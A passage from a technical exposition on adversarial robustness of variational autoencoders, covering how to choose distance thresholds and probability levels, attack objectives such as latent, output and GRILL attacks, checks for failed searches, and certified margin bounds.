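The same argument gives a sufficient threshold for other levels, r > √(Tr Σ/(1 − ε)). At ε = 0.9 this is 0.316 for the example, nearly twice the true minimum of 0.164. It is simpler to draw a few thousand clean reconstructions, compute their distances from the reference point and use the ε-quantile as the threshold. If the reference is an independent clean sample, these thresholds all grow by a factor of √2 in the example, so the true minimum at level 0.5 becomes 0.095. When Camuto and colleagues measured the minimum r in trained models, it rose with the encoder's noise,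 as expected.

Setting r from each model's own spread can make a noisier model appear more robust. In one appendix experiment, Camuto and colleagues choose r so that 90% of clean reconstructions fall within it, then compute their lower bound on the margin. For the example, this rule gives r = 0.164 and a margin of 0.033 at level 0.5. Doubling σ gives r = 0.329 and a margin of 0.066. The second model appears twice as robust, although its encoder is exactly as sensitive and its reconstructions are noisier. A comparison needs one r for all models, large enough for the noisiest of them.

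### How large r should be

The upper limit on r depends on what the reconstruction is for. The same question arises for regression models, which predict a number instead of a category. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) sets no threshold and just reports the error on attacked inputs, on the grounds that regression has no natural margin.

Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, use a threshold ε and expect a stable function to satisfy |f(x) − f(x + Δ)| ≤ ε for a small change Δ. Camuto and colleagues describe r-robustness as a probabilistic version of this criterion. In the regression papers, ε is a distance in the output, so it corresponds to r in r-robustness. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) fixes the permitted output distance and looks for the largest input radius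 within which the output stays within that distance. This radius is a robustness margin for a deterministic model.

Nguyen and Raff also explain that the threshold can't be zero because the true value usually changes with the input, so a model whose output never changed would be wrong. Ideally the model's output would change by no more than the true function's, but nobody knows the true function. They therefore estimate the permitted change at each training point from the difference between its label and its nearest neighbor's, and penalize only larger changes during training.

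Their reasoning also applies to VAEs. An ideal autoencoder reproduces every normal input, so if a perturbation turns one normal input into another, the reconstruction should move by the full length of the perturbation. If the threshold were smaller than the budget, this correct behavior could be classed as damage. The lower limit on r is therefore roughly the budget plus the spread from sampling.

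The upper limit for r can be set at half the distance from the original to the nearest training example that means something different to the user, such as an image of another digit. Below that limit, any reconstruction within r of the original is closer to the original than to that example. Pixel distance can't guarantee that the meaning survives, as the altered digit in a contract shows, but this rule excludes thresholds that are clearly too large.

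Published thresholds are large by this standard. Camuto and colleagues use r = 4 on MNIST, and Barrett and colleagues use r = 8 with ε = 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing 16 pixels from black to white moves an image by 4, and changing 64 moves it by 8. MNIST pixels have a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, so a typical image is about 9.4 away from a blank one. A thin digit such as a 1 is closer to blank, so a reconstruction that erased it completely could count as undamaged at r = 8. These thresholds are good enough for ranking models or checking a theorem, but a margin at r = 8 doesn't guarantee that the digit stays legible. Readers also can't compare the margins in the two papers, because the papers use different values of r and different reference points.

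### Choosing the probability level

A level of one half is convenient for theory but weak for most uses. Just inside the margin, an r-robust model may fail almost half the time. An attacker who can submit the same input five times, with fresh noise each time, could then succeed at least once with a probability of about 97%. A level of 0.9 is still modest, because the probability of at least one success in ten attempts can be as high as 65%.

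If a system may fail with probability at most q over n independent uses, then ε must be at least (1 − q)^(1/n). For a 1% risk over 100 uses, this gives 0.9999. At that level, the example's margin against the mean reconstruction shrinks from 0.100 to 0.026. Verifying that level by sampling also takes many draws. Even if no reconstruction exceeds r, we need about 30,000 draws for a single perturbation to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in 10,000.

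Reporting the margin only at level 0.5 can also miss the harm from noise. If we double σ in the example to 0.2, the margin at level 0.5 stays at 0.100, since the median shift hasn't changed, but the margin at level 0.9 falls from 0.074 to 0.049. A researcher who tests whether a noisier encoder is safer should therefore report the margin for at least one high level as well as for the median.

A low ε is acceptable when the system averages many reconstructions or when a person can ask for another one. For a medical scan or a compressed contract, where one bad reconstruction may go unnoticed and do lasting harm, ε should be close to 1. If the required ε leaves no margin at a sensible r, the developer can decode the encoder mean without sampling. The margin is then the same for every ε, and in the example it is 0.100.

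### Outputs that are not plain vectors

The definitions need only a distance between outputs, which doesn't have to be l2. In *Center Smoothing*, Kumar and Goldstein (2021) work with outputs such as images and bounding boxes, under almost any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality at least approximately. They bound how far the output can move when the input moves by a given l2 distance. To get this bound, they replace the model f with a smoothed model, which adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs.

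Let R be a radius such that the ball around the clean smoothed output contains more than half of f's noisy outputs for every perturbed input within the budget. For each such input, the smallest ball containing half of the outputs then has a radius of at most R. The probabilities of the two balls sum to more than one, so the balls must overlap. By the triangle inequality, their centers are at most 2R apart, which gives the guarantee.

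Kumar and Goldstein find R without trying every perturbation by using a higher quantile of the clean outputs. If the perturbation budget equals the standard deviation of the added noise, a ball that holds about 87% of the outputs for noisy copies of the clean input still holds at least 55% after any allowed perturbation. If the budget is twice the standard deviation, the ball must hold about 98% to keep 55%. In practice, the method approximates the center by the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which weakens the guarantee from 2R to 3R.

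The models they tested included autoencoders with 256 latent variables on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. They measured distance by adding up the differences between neighboring pixels in the difference image, so brightening every pixel equally counts as no change. They call this total variation distance, but it is unrelated to the distance between probability distributions of the same name. Smoothing moved the outputs by much less than the certified distance, so it reduced accuracy only slightly. Each certificate took one to three minutes to compute and used up to a million noisy copies of the input.

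The example shows how the method relates to r-robustness. Suppose the model decodes the encoder mean, and smoothing adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input coordinate. The noisy outputs are spread symmetrically around the mean reconstruction, so the smoothed output equals the mean reconstruction. At a budget of 0.1 it moves by 0.5, the same as without smoothing, and the 2R guarantee bounds the movement at 1.05, about twice the actual value. Smoothing doesn't make a linear model less sensitive, but it helps where f changes abruptly, because a few outlying outputs can't move the center far.

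### Robustness to most perturbations

Other definitions take the probability over the perturbations instead of the model's noise. Robey and colleagues draw δ at random from the allowed set, usually uniformly, and count a classifier as robust at an input if it errs on at most a fraction ρ of the draws. For a general loss, they minimize its (1 − ρ)-quantile over the perturbations. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that a random perturbation does not fool a classifier.

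A VAE with a margin of 0.1 resists every perturbation shorter than 0.1, and the only randomness comes from the VAE's own sampling. This differs from (r, ε)-robustness, despite the resemblance, because a model that resists 99% of perturbations may still fail on the ones an attacker would choose.

Robey and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy can be much higher under random perturbations than under attack. On CIFAR-10 with an l∞ budget of 8/255, their training method gave correct labels for 88.6% of test images under at least 99% of random perturbations, compared with 79.2% for standard training. Against a gradient-based attack with the same budget, its accuracy was 0.7%. Training on attacked images gave 82.3% on the random-perturbation measure and 47.1% against the attack.

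They also proved that, for a linear classifier separating two Gaussian clouds, the accuracy lost by requiring robustness to all but a fixed share of perturbations vanishes as the number of input coordinates grows. The loss does not vanish if the classifier must be robust to every perturbation. They present this as an advantage, which it is for sensor noise, but it is worrying for deliberate attacks because in high dimensions requiring robustness to 99% of perturbations is only slightly stricter than requiring ordinary accuracy.

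The example behaves the same way. With two coordinates and an l2 budget of 0.12, about 8% of perturbations drawn uniformly from the ball move the mean reconstruction by more than 0.5. In the version that spreads the same sensitivity over 600 unused directions, almost none do, although the worst perturbation still moves the mean reconstruction by 0.6.

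## Searching for the worst perturbation

Worst-case loss and robustness margin both depend on the most damaging perturbation within the budget. In the two-coordinate example, a formula gives that perturbation because the encoder and decoder are linear. Neural networks have no such formula, so researchers use gradients to search for the perturbation.

### Following the gradient

Projected gradient ascent repeats two operations. It moves the perturbation a step in the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and if the result exceeds the budget, it returns to the nearest allowed point. With step size s, one iteration is

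δ ← P(δ + s∇L(δ)),

where P is the projection back into the budget. For an l2 budget c, P shrinks a perturbation that is too long to length c without changing its direction. For an l∞ budget, P cuts every entry to the range from −c to c. Attacks on images also keep x + δ within the valid pixel range.

In the example, with input (1, 0), an l2 budget of 0.1 and the squared shift of the mean reconstruction as the loss, L = (δ₁ + √24·δ₂)². From δ = (0.01, 0) with a step size of 1, the first step gives (0.030, 0.098), which slightly exceeds the budget, and projection shortens it to (0.029, 0.096). This perturbation shifts the reconstruction by 0.498. The second step gives (0.020, 0.098) after projection and reaches the maximum shift of 0.5.

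A search that starts at δ = 0 never moves, because the loss has its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Ramanaik and colleagues therefore start from random noise much smaller than the budget. In the example, almost any start leads to one of two equally damaging perturbations. But the loss of a real network has many local peaks, so researchers commonly repeat the search from several random starts and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

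If the budget is small enough for the network to behave almost linearly, a single long step along the gradient is nearly optimal. *Secure Distributed RIS-MIMO over Double Scattering Channels* (2025) derives this for an autoencoder that encodes radio messages, where the most damaging perturbation lines up with the gradient of the decoder's loss. Larger budgets need many steps because the gradient changes along the way.

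### Why random noise is no substitute

Random noise takes much less computation than a search but does far less damage, as in the example with 600 unused directions. The difference in damage depends on the cosine of the angle between the noise and the worst direction. For a random direction in d dimensions, the squared cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d. The typical cosine with any fixed direction is therefore 1/√d. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the typical cosine is 1/√784 = 1/28.

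If the encoder responds to only one direction in a 784-dimensional input space, random noise typically moves the code about 1/28 as far as the worst perturbation of the same length. Trying many random directions hardly helps, since only about one in 100 million has a cosine above 0.2 with the sensitive direction. The gap is smaller when the encoder responds to several directions. With 20 equally sensitive ones, random noise typically moves the code √(20/784) ≈ 0.16 times as far as the worst perturbation.

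*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) compares adversarial perturbations with random noise of the same magnitude on MNIST. The attacks caused many digits to be reconstructed as a digit the attacker chose, while the noise did not noticeably change the reconstructions.

### What the attacker optimizes

A targeted attack tries to make the VAE reconstruct a particular image t. The direct version works on the output and minimizes

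‖g(z_δ) − t‖₂ + C‖δ‖₂,

where the constant C sets the price of distorting the input. When Tabacof and colleagues tried to attack the output, they only managed to blur the reconstruction. They then attacked the code instead, minimizing

KL(q(z|x + δ) ‖ q(z|t)) + C‖δ‖₂.

If the two encodings match, the decoder produces the same distribution of reconstructions for both inputs, so this latent attack does not need to run the decoder. Minimizing the l2 distance between codes worked well enough for ordinary autoencoders, but minimizing the KL divergence worked better for VAEs. The attacks essentially reached the target with much less distortion than turning the original image directly into the target would require. MNIST models were much harder to attack than models of house numbers, and VAEs were slightly harder to attack than ordinary autoencoders.

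The penalty C‖δ‖₂ controls the size of the perturbation only indirectly, and some sizes may not result from any value of C. In the example, let the original be (1, 0) and the target (2, 0). A perturbation of length c in the worst direction leaves the code 1 − 5c short of the target, so the latent attack minimizes 50(1 − 5c)² + Cc. As C falls from 500 to 0, the solution rises smoothly from c = 0 to c = 0.2, where the attack reaches the target. The output attack on the mean reconstruction minimizes (1 − 5c) + Cc. Because this is linear in c, the solution jumps from 0 to 0.2 when C drops below 5, and no value of C makes 0.1 the unique solution. Barrett and colleagues replace the penalty with a fixed budget, which avoids this problem and lets them compare models at equal perturbation sizes.

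Kos and colleagues compared three targeted attacks, mainly on a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained together with a second network that judges whether its images look real:

- The classifier attack trains a classifier on the codes and then perturbs the input until the classifier assigns the target class.
- The VAE-loss attack uses the model's training loss, but compares the reconstruction with the target's reconstruction instead of with the input.
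- The latent attack minimizes the l2 distance between the code and a target code, which can belong to one image or be the average for a class.

All three used the same number of optimization steps. The table shows the mean l2 length of the perturbations and the time needed to produce 1,000 of them.

| Attack | MNIST length | MNIST time | House numbers length | House numbers time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
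| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 s | 1.77 | 274 s |
| VAE loss | 3.68 | 734 s | 2.36 | 895 s |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 s | 2.80 | 242 s |

The VAE-loss attack is slow because it runs the decoder at every step. On MNIST it succeeded about as often as the latent attack but needed larger perturbations. On house numbers, about 85 of 100 latent attacks produced a convincing zero, compared with about 5 for the VAE-loss attack, though the latent attack's larger perturbations may explain part of the gap. On faces, the VAE-loss attack worked better, with slightly less distortion. The classifier attack fooled its classifier every time on MNIST, but many reconstructions did not show the target digit.

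Latent attacks have a similar weakness, because the decoder may barely respond to the latent variable that is easiest to move. Suppose a perturbation of length c can move one latent variable by 8c, which the decoder shrinks to 0.8c, or another by 5c, which the decoder passes on in full. An attack that maximizes the distance between codes moves the first variable and changes the reconstruction by less than a sixth of the possible amount.

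An untargeted attack has no target image and only moves the code or the reconstruction as far as possible. When Kos and colleagues tried this on the code, with a penalty instead of a budget, it usually failed because the distance between codes can grow without limit. In the example this attack would minimize −5c + Cc, so the best perturbation is infinitely long for C below 5 and zero for C above 5. With a fixed budget the problem has a sensible solution. The maximum damage attack is the untargeted output attack with such a budget:

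maximize ‖g(z_δ) − a‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ c.

The solution to this untargeted problem moves the reconstruction at least as far as any targeted perturbation within the same budget. Targeted attacks are the right test of whether an attacker can choose what the recipient sees, but estimating R(c) or a margin requires the untargeted version.

Later work uses the same objectives on larger models. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) covers attacks with and without a target, including successful ones on a deep hierarchical VAE. In 2026, Demchenko and colleagues used both an untargeted latent attack and the perceptual attack against detectors of generated images. They expect the largest change in the code to come from leaving the region of normal images, outside which the decoder reconstructs poorly.

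### Searching when the code is random

To maximize the expected loss, the search draws K values of the noise η at each step, computes the gradient for each, and moves along the average gradient. The random error of this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

The noise matters most at the start of the search. In the example, the squared loss for a shift s is (s + 0.1η)², with derivative 2s + 0.2η. At s = 0.01 the derivative has mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.2, so its estimate from a single draw has the wrong sign 46% of the time. Averaging K = 100 draws reduces this to 16%. At s = 0.4 the mean is 0.8, and even a single draw almost never gives the wrong sign.

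One noise draw per step can be enough for optimizers such as Adam, which average gradients over successive steps. The L-BFGS-B optimizer used by Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues compares loss values between steps, so if the noise changes, an apparent improvement may come from the new draw rather than a better perturbation. Reusing the same set of draws at every step avoids this, but the search then fits the perturbation to those draws. In either case, researchers should measure the perturbation's damage with new noise.

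Published studies handle the noise differently. Tabacof and colleagues averaged each reported distance over 100 samples. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues ran 128 attacks for each setting and averaged their results, which differs from testing one perturbation on 128 noise draws. Kos and colleagues decoded the encoder mean in their main experiments and found in a separate test that sampling usually made little visible difference.

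An attacker can also raise the encoder standard deviation σ on purpose. *VOID* (2026) describes a tool that amplifies the variance of pictures' latent codes to protect them from imitation by image generators. Fine-tuning the whole generator to undo the protection made no progress for over 70 steps, because the inflated variance made the gradients unstable. Adding a KL penalty on the encoding sped up the fine-tuning, but the edited images remained badly blurred. Camuto and colleagues found that most attacks work through the encoder mean, but a search that holds σ fixed would miss this one.

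### Comparing models without a threshold

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues proposed the area under the distortion–distortion curve (AUDDC) to rank models without deciding how close to the target counts as success. For each pair of original and target images, they ran a targeted attack with many values of C, plotted each result as a point, and joined the points to form the curve. The horizontal axis shows the length of the perturbation, scaled so that 1 is the distance from the original to the target. The vertical axis shows the distance from the reconstruction to the target, scaled so that 1 is the value without an attack and 0 is the value when the VAE reconstructs the target image itself. The AUDDC is low when small perturbations bring the reconstruction close to the target, and near 1 when the attacks fail.

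For the example pair above, the curve falls from 1 to 0 by a distortion of 0.2 and stays there, so the AUDDC is 0.10. A score far above 0.50 is suspicious because an ideal autoencoder, which copies every input exactly, scores 0.50. To make its output match the target, an attacker has to move the input the full distance to the target, and the output approaches the target at a steady rate.

The 2018 study tested six types of model: a fully connected VAE, a convolutional VAE and four versions of DRAW, a VAE that builds up its reconstruction over several steps and uses an attention mechanism to restrict each step to a small window of the image. It tested each model on three datasets, with two code sizes and two types of attack, one on the code and one on the output, making 72 combinations. For each combination, the researchers attacked 20 image pairs at 51 values of C. They ran 128 attacks for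 each pair at each value, or about 9.4 million attacks in total.

The averages over all datasets, multiplied by 100, were as follows. In the published table, an asterisk marks the DRAW versions *without* attention.

| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
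| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

The most resistant model, DRAW with 16 steps and attention, scored 95 against latent attacks but only 47 against output attacks. Both scores measure the distance from the reconstruction to the target, so the output attack found much better perturbations than the latent attack did.

The score of 95 is also implausible as a measure of DRAW's resistance. A falling curve with an area of 0.95 can have dropped by at most a tenth at half the full distortion. An attacker can use that much distortion by averaging the original and target images. For the score to be accurate, DRAW would have to reconstruct this average as something almost as far from the target as the original is. A failed search is a more likely explanation. The reported confidence intervals, ±1 for the latent attack and ±3 for the output attack, would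 not show such a failure because they reflect only the variation between measurements.

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that both the repeated steps and the attention mechanism make DRAW more resistant. The results of the output attacks only partly support this. Increasing the steps from 1 to 16 barely changed the score without attention (27 to 26), but raised it from 37 to 47 with attention. If we compare the models by their lower scores, DRAW with 16 steps and attention still comes first, but it leads the convolutional VAE by only 20 points, compared with 68 under latent attacks.

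The study's starting points may have contributed to the failures. The paper gives the initial perturbation's range as 10⁻⁸ to 10⁸. Unless this is a misprint, the optimizer's pixel limits would have turned nearly every starting image completely white.

### Estimating the robustness margin

Camuto and colleagues estimate the margin by attacking at a large radius and shrinking it until the attacks fail. Barrett and colleagues give the clearer version of the algorithm:

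1. Set the radius R to a value larger than the expected margin.
2. Run T maximum damage attacks from different random starts, each with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R.
3. For each resulting perturbation, draw S pairs of reconstructions, one from the perturbed input and one from the clean input. Calculate the fraction of pairs that are at most r apart.
4. If all T fractions exceed ε, return R as the estimated margin. Otherwise reduce R by a fixed step and go back to step 2. If R reaches zero, report that there is no positive margin.

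Camuto and colleagues start at R = 10 and use five restarts. In their printed version, the radius shrinks after every restart, so each of the five attacks tests a different radius and only the last one determines whether the loop continues. The later version is the better one to implement.

The step size limits the precision of the estimate, and smaller steps require more attacks. Lowering the radius from 10 to 0 in steps of 0.1, with five restarts at each radius, can take 500 attacks. Halving the search interval each time takes only about 35 for the same precision, provided the attacks are strong enough that success at one radius implies success at every larger one.

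Each fraction in step 3 also has a sampling error, with standard error √(p(1 − p)/S) if the true probability is p. For p = 0.5, this is 0.05 with 100 pairs and 0.016 with 1,000. Dividing the error in the probability by the rate at which the probability changes with the radius gives the error in the radius. In the example at level 0.5, measured against the clean mean reconstruction, the probability changes by about 20 per unit of radius, so an error of 0.05 in the probability shifts the margin of 0.100 by about 0.0025.

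Requiring all T fractions to exceed ε makes the estimate slightly conservative. At the example's true margin, one fraction based on 100 samples exceeds one half with probability 46%, but all five do with probability 2%, so the algorithm usually continues to a somewhat smaller radius.

A weak attack causes a much larger error and always overstates robustness. If the attack finds a perturbation that moves the reconstruction only half as far as the worst one, it needs twice the radius to cross the threshold. In the example, the estimated margin would be 0.2 instead of 0.1. More samples don't help, because they only make the estimate of the wrong perturbation's damage more precise. Restarts help only if some of them avoid whatever made the attack weak.

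Barrett and colleagues state that, with perfect optimization and infinitely many samples, a failed maximum damage attack at radius c shows that the margin is at least c. This conclusion also requires the perturbation with the greatest average distance to be the one most likely to exceed r, which need not be true. Suppose one perturbation always moves the reconstruction by 0.6, and another moves it by 2 in 40% of draws and not at all in the rest. With r = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, only the first breaks the robustness condition. The second has the larger average distance, 0.8, so a perfect search for the largest average distance would choose it, and the algorithm would wrongly accept the radius.

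The search cannot maximize the threshold loss directly, because that loss jumps from 0 to 1 and has zero gradient everywhere else. Replacing the jump with a steep, smooth S-shaped curve centered on r gives a usable gradient and comes closer to the probability that defines the margin.

### When gradients vanish

Ramanaik and colleagues studied one reason why attacks on autoencoders stall. An algorithm computes the gradient with respect to the input by starting from the loss at the output and multiplying by the transposed Jacobian of each layer in turn. A layer's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. In an ill-conditioned layer, the largest singular value is far greater than the smallest, and the gradient nearly disappears along directions with singular values near zero. Three layers that each shrink a component of the gradient by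 a factor of 100 reduce it to a millionth. Autoencoders are prone to this because they compress many inputs into a short code.

In a nonlinear model, unlike a linear one, a tiny gradient doesn't show that a direction is harmless, because it describes the model only near the current point. Suppose the example's decoder returned (1, 0) for every code up to 1.4 and its output then rose steeply to (2, 0) at 1.45. For the input (1, 0), a perturbation of length 0.1 can move the code to 1.5 and the reconstruction by a full unit. An output attack on the mean reconstruction that starts near δ = 0 has zero gradient there and stops, while a latent attack pushes the code past the steep part.

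Their remedy, GRILL (Gradient Signal Restoration in Ill-Conditioned Layers), combines the two kinds of attack. For a network of n layers, let D_k be the distance between the clean and perturbed signals after layer k, and D the distance between the two final outputs. GRILL maximizes

D × (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_{n−1}).

By the product rule, the gradient is

(D₁ + … + D_{n−1})∇D + D(∇D₁ + … + ∇D_{n−1}).

If ∇D has nearly vanished, the second term still contains gradients from earlier layers, which pass through fewer ill-conditioned layers to reach the input. The factor D gives these gradients more weight once the output has started to move, so GRILL needs the output to move at least slightly. With the perfectly flat decoder above, D is zero at the start, so GRILL would stall just as the output attack does.

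The researchers tested five autoencoders, limiting the l∞ norm of the perturbation and measuring the l2 change in the reconstruction across 2,000 images for each attack. Three were VAEs trained on faces: a β-VAE, which gives the KL term extra weight; a TC-VAE, which penalizes dependence between latent variables; and NVAE, a deep VAE with a hierarchy of latent variables. The others were DiffAE, which decodes with a diffusion model, and a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The main figures come from universal perturbations, which apply the same δ to every image.

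| Model | Ill-conditioning | Gain over best earlier attack | Largest gain with a defense active |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | mild | about none | 78% |
| TC-VAE | mild | up to 13% | 35% |
| NVAE | severe, many layers | 38% to 57% | 102% |
| DiffAE | severe, one layer | 14% to 16% | 15% |
| Masked autoencoder | mild | about none | none |

The NVAE result is ambiguously worded, but 38% to 57% is most likely the range of gains across different budgets. The defense in the last column adjusts the latent code at inference, and the attacks were designed to account for this. If damage grows in proportion to the budget, an attack that misses a 57% gain overstates the margin by 57%, and one that misses a 102% gain makes the margin look about twice as large as it is.

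The results broadly fit the explanation. During the earlier attacks on NVAE and DiffAE, the gradients stayed mostly near zero and the damage leveled off early, while GRILL had larger gradients and its damage kept growing. Using more of NVAE's intermediate layers also made the attack stronger. But GRILL's gain on TC-VAE, which is only mildly ill-conditioned, suggests that it does more than restore gradients.

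GRILL's largest gains also come from an incomplete comparison. Decoding is slow for NVAE and DiffAE, so Ramanaik and colleagues ran GRILL and the earlier attacks on these models' encoders alone and did not include an output attack. On DRAW, the output attack was far stronger than the latent one, so part of GRILL's advantage on NVAE could disappear against an output attack. The results would still show that the latent attacks were too weak.

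GRILL takes about as much compute per step as a latent attack, so there is little reason to leave it out of an evaluation. It should not replace the other objectives, since it did no better than they did on the β-VAE and the masked autoencoder without a defense.

### Checks that reveal a failed search

Some checks of the search use perturbations whose effect is already known. In a targeted attack with C = 0, distortion is not penalized, so the attacker can submit the target image itself. A search that ends far from the target has therefore failed, however robust the model is. For an untargeted attack with a very small budget, the expected damage is the budget times the largest singular value of the Jacobian from input to mean reconstruction. In the example, this singular value is 5, so an attack with a budget of 0.01 should move the mean reconstruction by 0.05. For a large network, repeatedly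 multiplying a vector by the Jacobian and its transpose yields the singular value without computing the whole matrix.

The worst-case damage should never fall as the budget grows, because every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. A dip in the curve means that the search at the larger budget missed a more damaging perturbation, and restarting it from the smaller budget's solution fixes at least the dip. The attack should also do far more damage than random noise of the same length, unless the model is about equally sensitive in nearly all directions.

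Gradients that are near zero from the beginning, or damage that levels off after a few steps, suggest a flat region or an ill-conditioned layer. If the search has converged, doubling the number of steps should barely change the result, and different random starts should end with similar damage. Agreement between starts is weak evidence on its own, because they can all fail for the same reason.

Changing the objective is more informative. An evaluation should run a latent attack, an output attack and a combined one such as GRILL, measure the damage from all three in the same way with fresh noise, and keep the highest value for each input. A large gap between the results, like the one for DRAW, means that at least one search failed and the best one may have failed too. Applying the perturbations found for the undefended model is also useful when testing a defense. If they damage the defended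 model more than the attack run directly on it, the defense has hindered the search, and its apparent benefit is at least partly false.

When researchers publish their perturbations along with the reconstruction errors they measured, others can confirm those errors by running the model on the perturbed inputs. The published perturbations also provide a better starting point for later attacks.

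## Proving a bound that no perturbation can exceed

When an attack fails, a worse perturbation may still exist. A certificate rules this out because it is a proved bound for every perturbation within the budget. An attack tends to overestimate the robustness margin, while a valid certificate can only underestimate it, so the true margin lies between the two.

A certificate for a VAE must also account for the sampling noise. *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018) explains why taking the worst case over the noise as well as the input gives trivial results. A Gaussian latent variable can take extremely large, unlikely values, and a decoder can produce meaningless output from them. Certificates for VAEs therefore bound a probability, an average or a quantile.

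### A margin from the encoder's noise

Camuto and colleagues derive a bound from the spread of the encoder's own noise. Let p be the probability that, without any perturbation, the reconstruction stays within r of the clean mean reconstruction. Their bound on the margin at level one half is

R ≥ min σ · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖.

Here min σ is the encoder's smallest standard deviation at x, ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the encoder mean, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The bound is positive only if p is above one half, so the model must already be r-robust when the input is unperturbed.

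To derive it, let S be the set of codes whose reconstructions lie within r. A clean latent sample falls in S with probability p. A perturbation moves the mean of the Gaussian by a vector h, and we want to find the most probability S can lose for any decoder.

In units where the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, the worst possible S is a half-space H, which contains all codes on one side of a flat boundary, with the shift pointing straight at the boundary. The ratio of the shifted density to the clean density increases in the direction of the shift, so it is at most some number k inside H and at least k outside. If S is any other set with the same clean probability p, the part of S outside H has the same clean probability as the part of H outside S. After the shift, the first part has at least k times that probability and the second at most k times. S therefore keeps at least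 as much probability as H does, which is the Neyman–Pearson lemma applied to a shifted Gaussian.

For H the calculation has only one dimension. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the clean center. If the shift is s standard deviations long, where s² = Σ (hⱼ/σⱼ)², then

P(D ≤ r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s).

The right-hand side is above one half when s is less than Φ⁻¹(p). Since s is at most ‖h‖/min σ, every shift shorter than min σ · Φ⁻¹(p) is safe. Kumar and Goldstein use the same formula for noise added to the input and credit it to 2019 work on classifiers by Cohen and colleagues.

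What remains is to translate the shift in the code into a perturbation of the input. To first order h = Jδ, so ‖h‖ ≤ ‖J‖‖δ‖, and therefore

‖δ‖ ≥ ‖h‖/‖J‖.

A perturbation needs at least this length to cause a shift of length ‖h‖. Replacing ‖h‖ with the length of the shortest shift that could be dangerous gives the bound. In their appendix, Camuto and colleagues reverse this inequality, making it an upper limit on ‖δ‖. In the two-coordinate example, the perturbation (0.098, −0.02) has length 0.1 but does not move the encoder mean, so the reversed inequality would require 0.1 to be at most 0. The bound in their theorem has the correct direction.

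In the example, with r = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, a clean reconstruction leaves the allowed interval only if the noise exceeds five standard deviations. That gives Φ⁻¹(p) = 4.86 and a certified margin of 0.1 × 4.86/5 = 0.097, against a true margin of 0.100. The certified margin is slightly smaller because the decoder's safe set is an interval with two ends, whereas the proof assumes a half-space with the same probability.

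The same derivation also allows some improvements. For a level ε other than one half, we replace Φ⁻¹(p) with Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(ε). We can also replace the Frobenius norm of J with its largest singular value, which may be up to √20 ≈ 4.5 times smaller in a model with 20 latent variables. Dividing each row of J by its own σⱼ before taking the largest singular value also avoids pairing the smallest standard deviation with the most sensitive latent variable when these belong to different parts of the code.

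### When the local bound is a real certificate

The bound assumes that the perturbation changes the encoder mean but not σ. Known attacks on trained models do most of their damage through the mean, but this doesn't guarantee that all attacks will. Fixing σ to a constant for all inputs makes the assumption exact, and Camuto and colleagues note that this usually reduces performance only slightly.

The first-order step is a bigger problem. A network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, is piecewise linear, so h = Jδ is exact as long as the perturbed input stays in the same linear region, but it can fail badly outside that region. For example, if the encoder mean is max(0, 100(x − 0.01)), its Jacobian at x = 0 is zero, so the formula gives an infinite margin, yet a perturbation of 0.02 moves the code by 1. The result is an approximation, not a proof, unless someone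 checks that the certified ball fits inside one linear region or bounds the encoder's curvature.

We also have to estimate the probability p by sampling. If 10,000 sampled clean reconstructions all stay within r, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is at least 0.9997. Φ⁻¹(p) is then 3.43, and the example's bound drops from 0.097 to 0.069. Sampling lowers the bound most for encoders with little noise. If σ were 0.01 in the example, the true margin would still be 0.100, but even with a million draws we could certify only 0.009, because sampling limits Φ⁻¹(p) to about 4.5 and the bound multiplies it by σ. Ranking models by the sampled bound therefore favors noisy encoders, whether or not they are less sensitive.

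Camuto and colleagues compared the bound with margins estimated by attack, using five separately trained networks and 25 inputs. They found the bound relatively tight and its relation to the estimated margins nearly linear, even when the attack also changed σ. The bound therefore works well as a diagnostic for trained models and takes little compute, but it can't be used before training to predict how robust a model will be.

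### A margin from Lipschitz constants

Barrett and colleagues replace the Jacobian at one input with Lipschitz constants, which hold at every input, so they don't need the first-order approximation. Let M_g, M_μ and M_σ be Lipschitz constants of the decoder, the encoder mean and the encoder standard deviation. Let D be the distance between two random reconstructions, one decoded from z_δ, a latent sample for the perturbed input, and the other, the reference, decoded from z₀, an independent latent sample for the clean input.

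The decoder can stretch the distance between two codes by at most M_g, which gives

P(D > r) ≤ P(‖z_δ − z₀‖ > r/M_g).

The difference z_δ − z₀ is Gaussian. Its mean is the shift μ(x + δ) − μ(x), whose norm is at most M_μ‖δ‖, and its variance in each coordinate is the sum of the two encodings' variances. The total variance over all coordinates is at most (M_σ‖δ‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)², where ‖σ(x)‖ is the l2 norm of the vector of standard deviations. The proof then bounds the probability in two ways.

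One is Markov's inequality for the squared distance:

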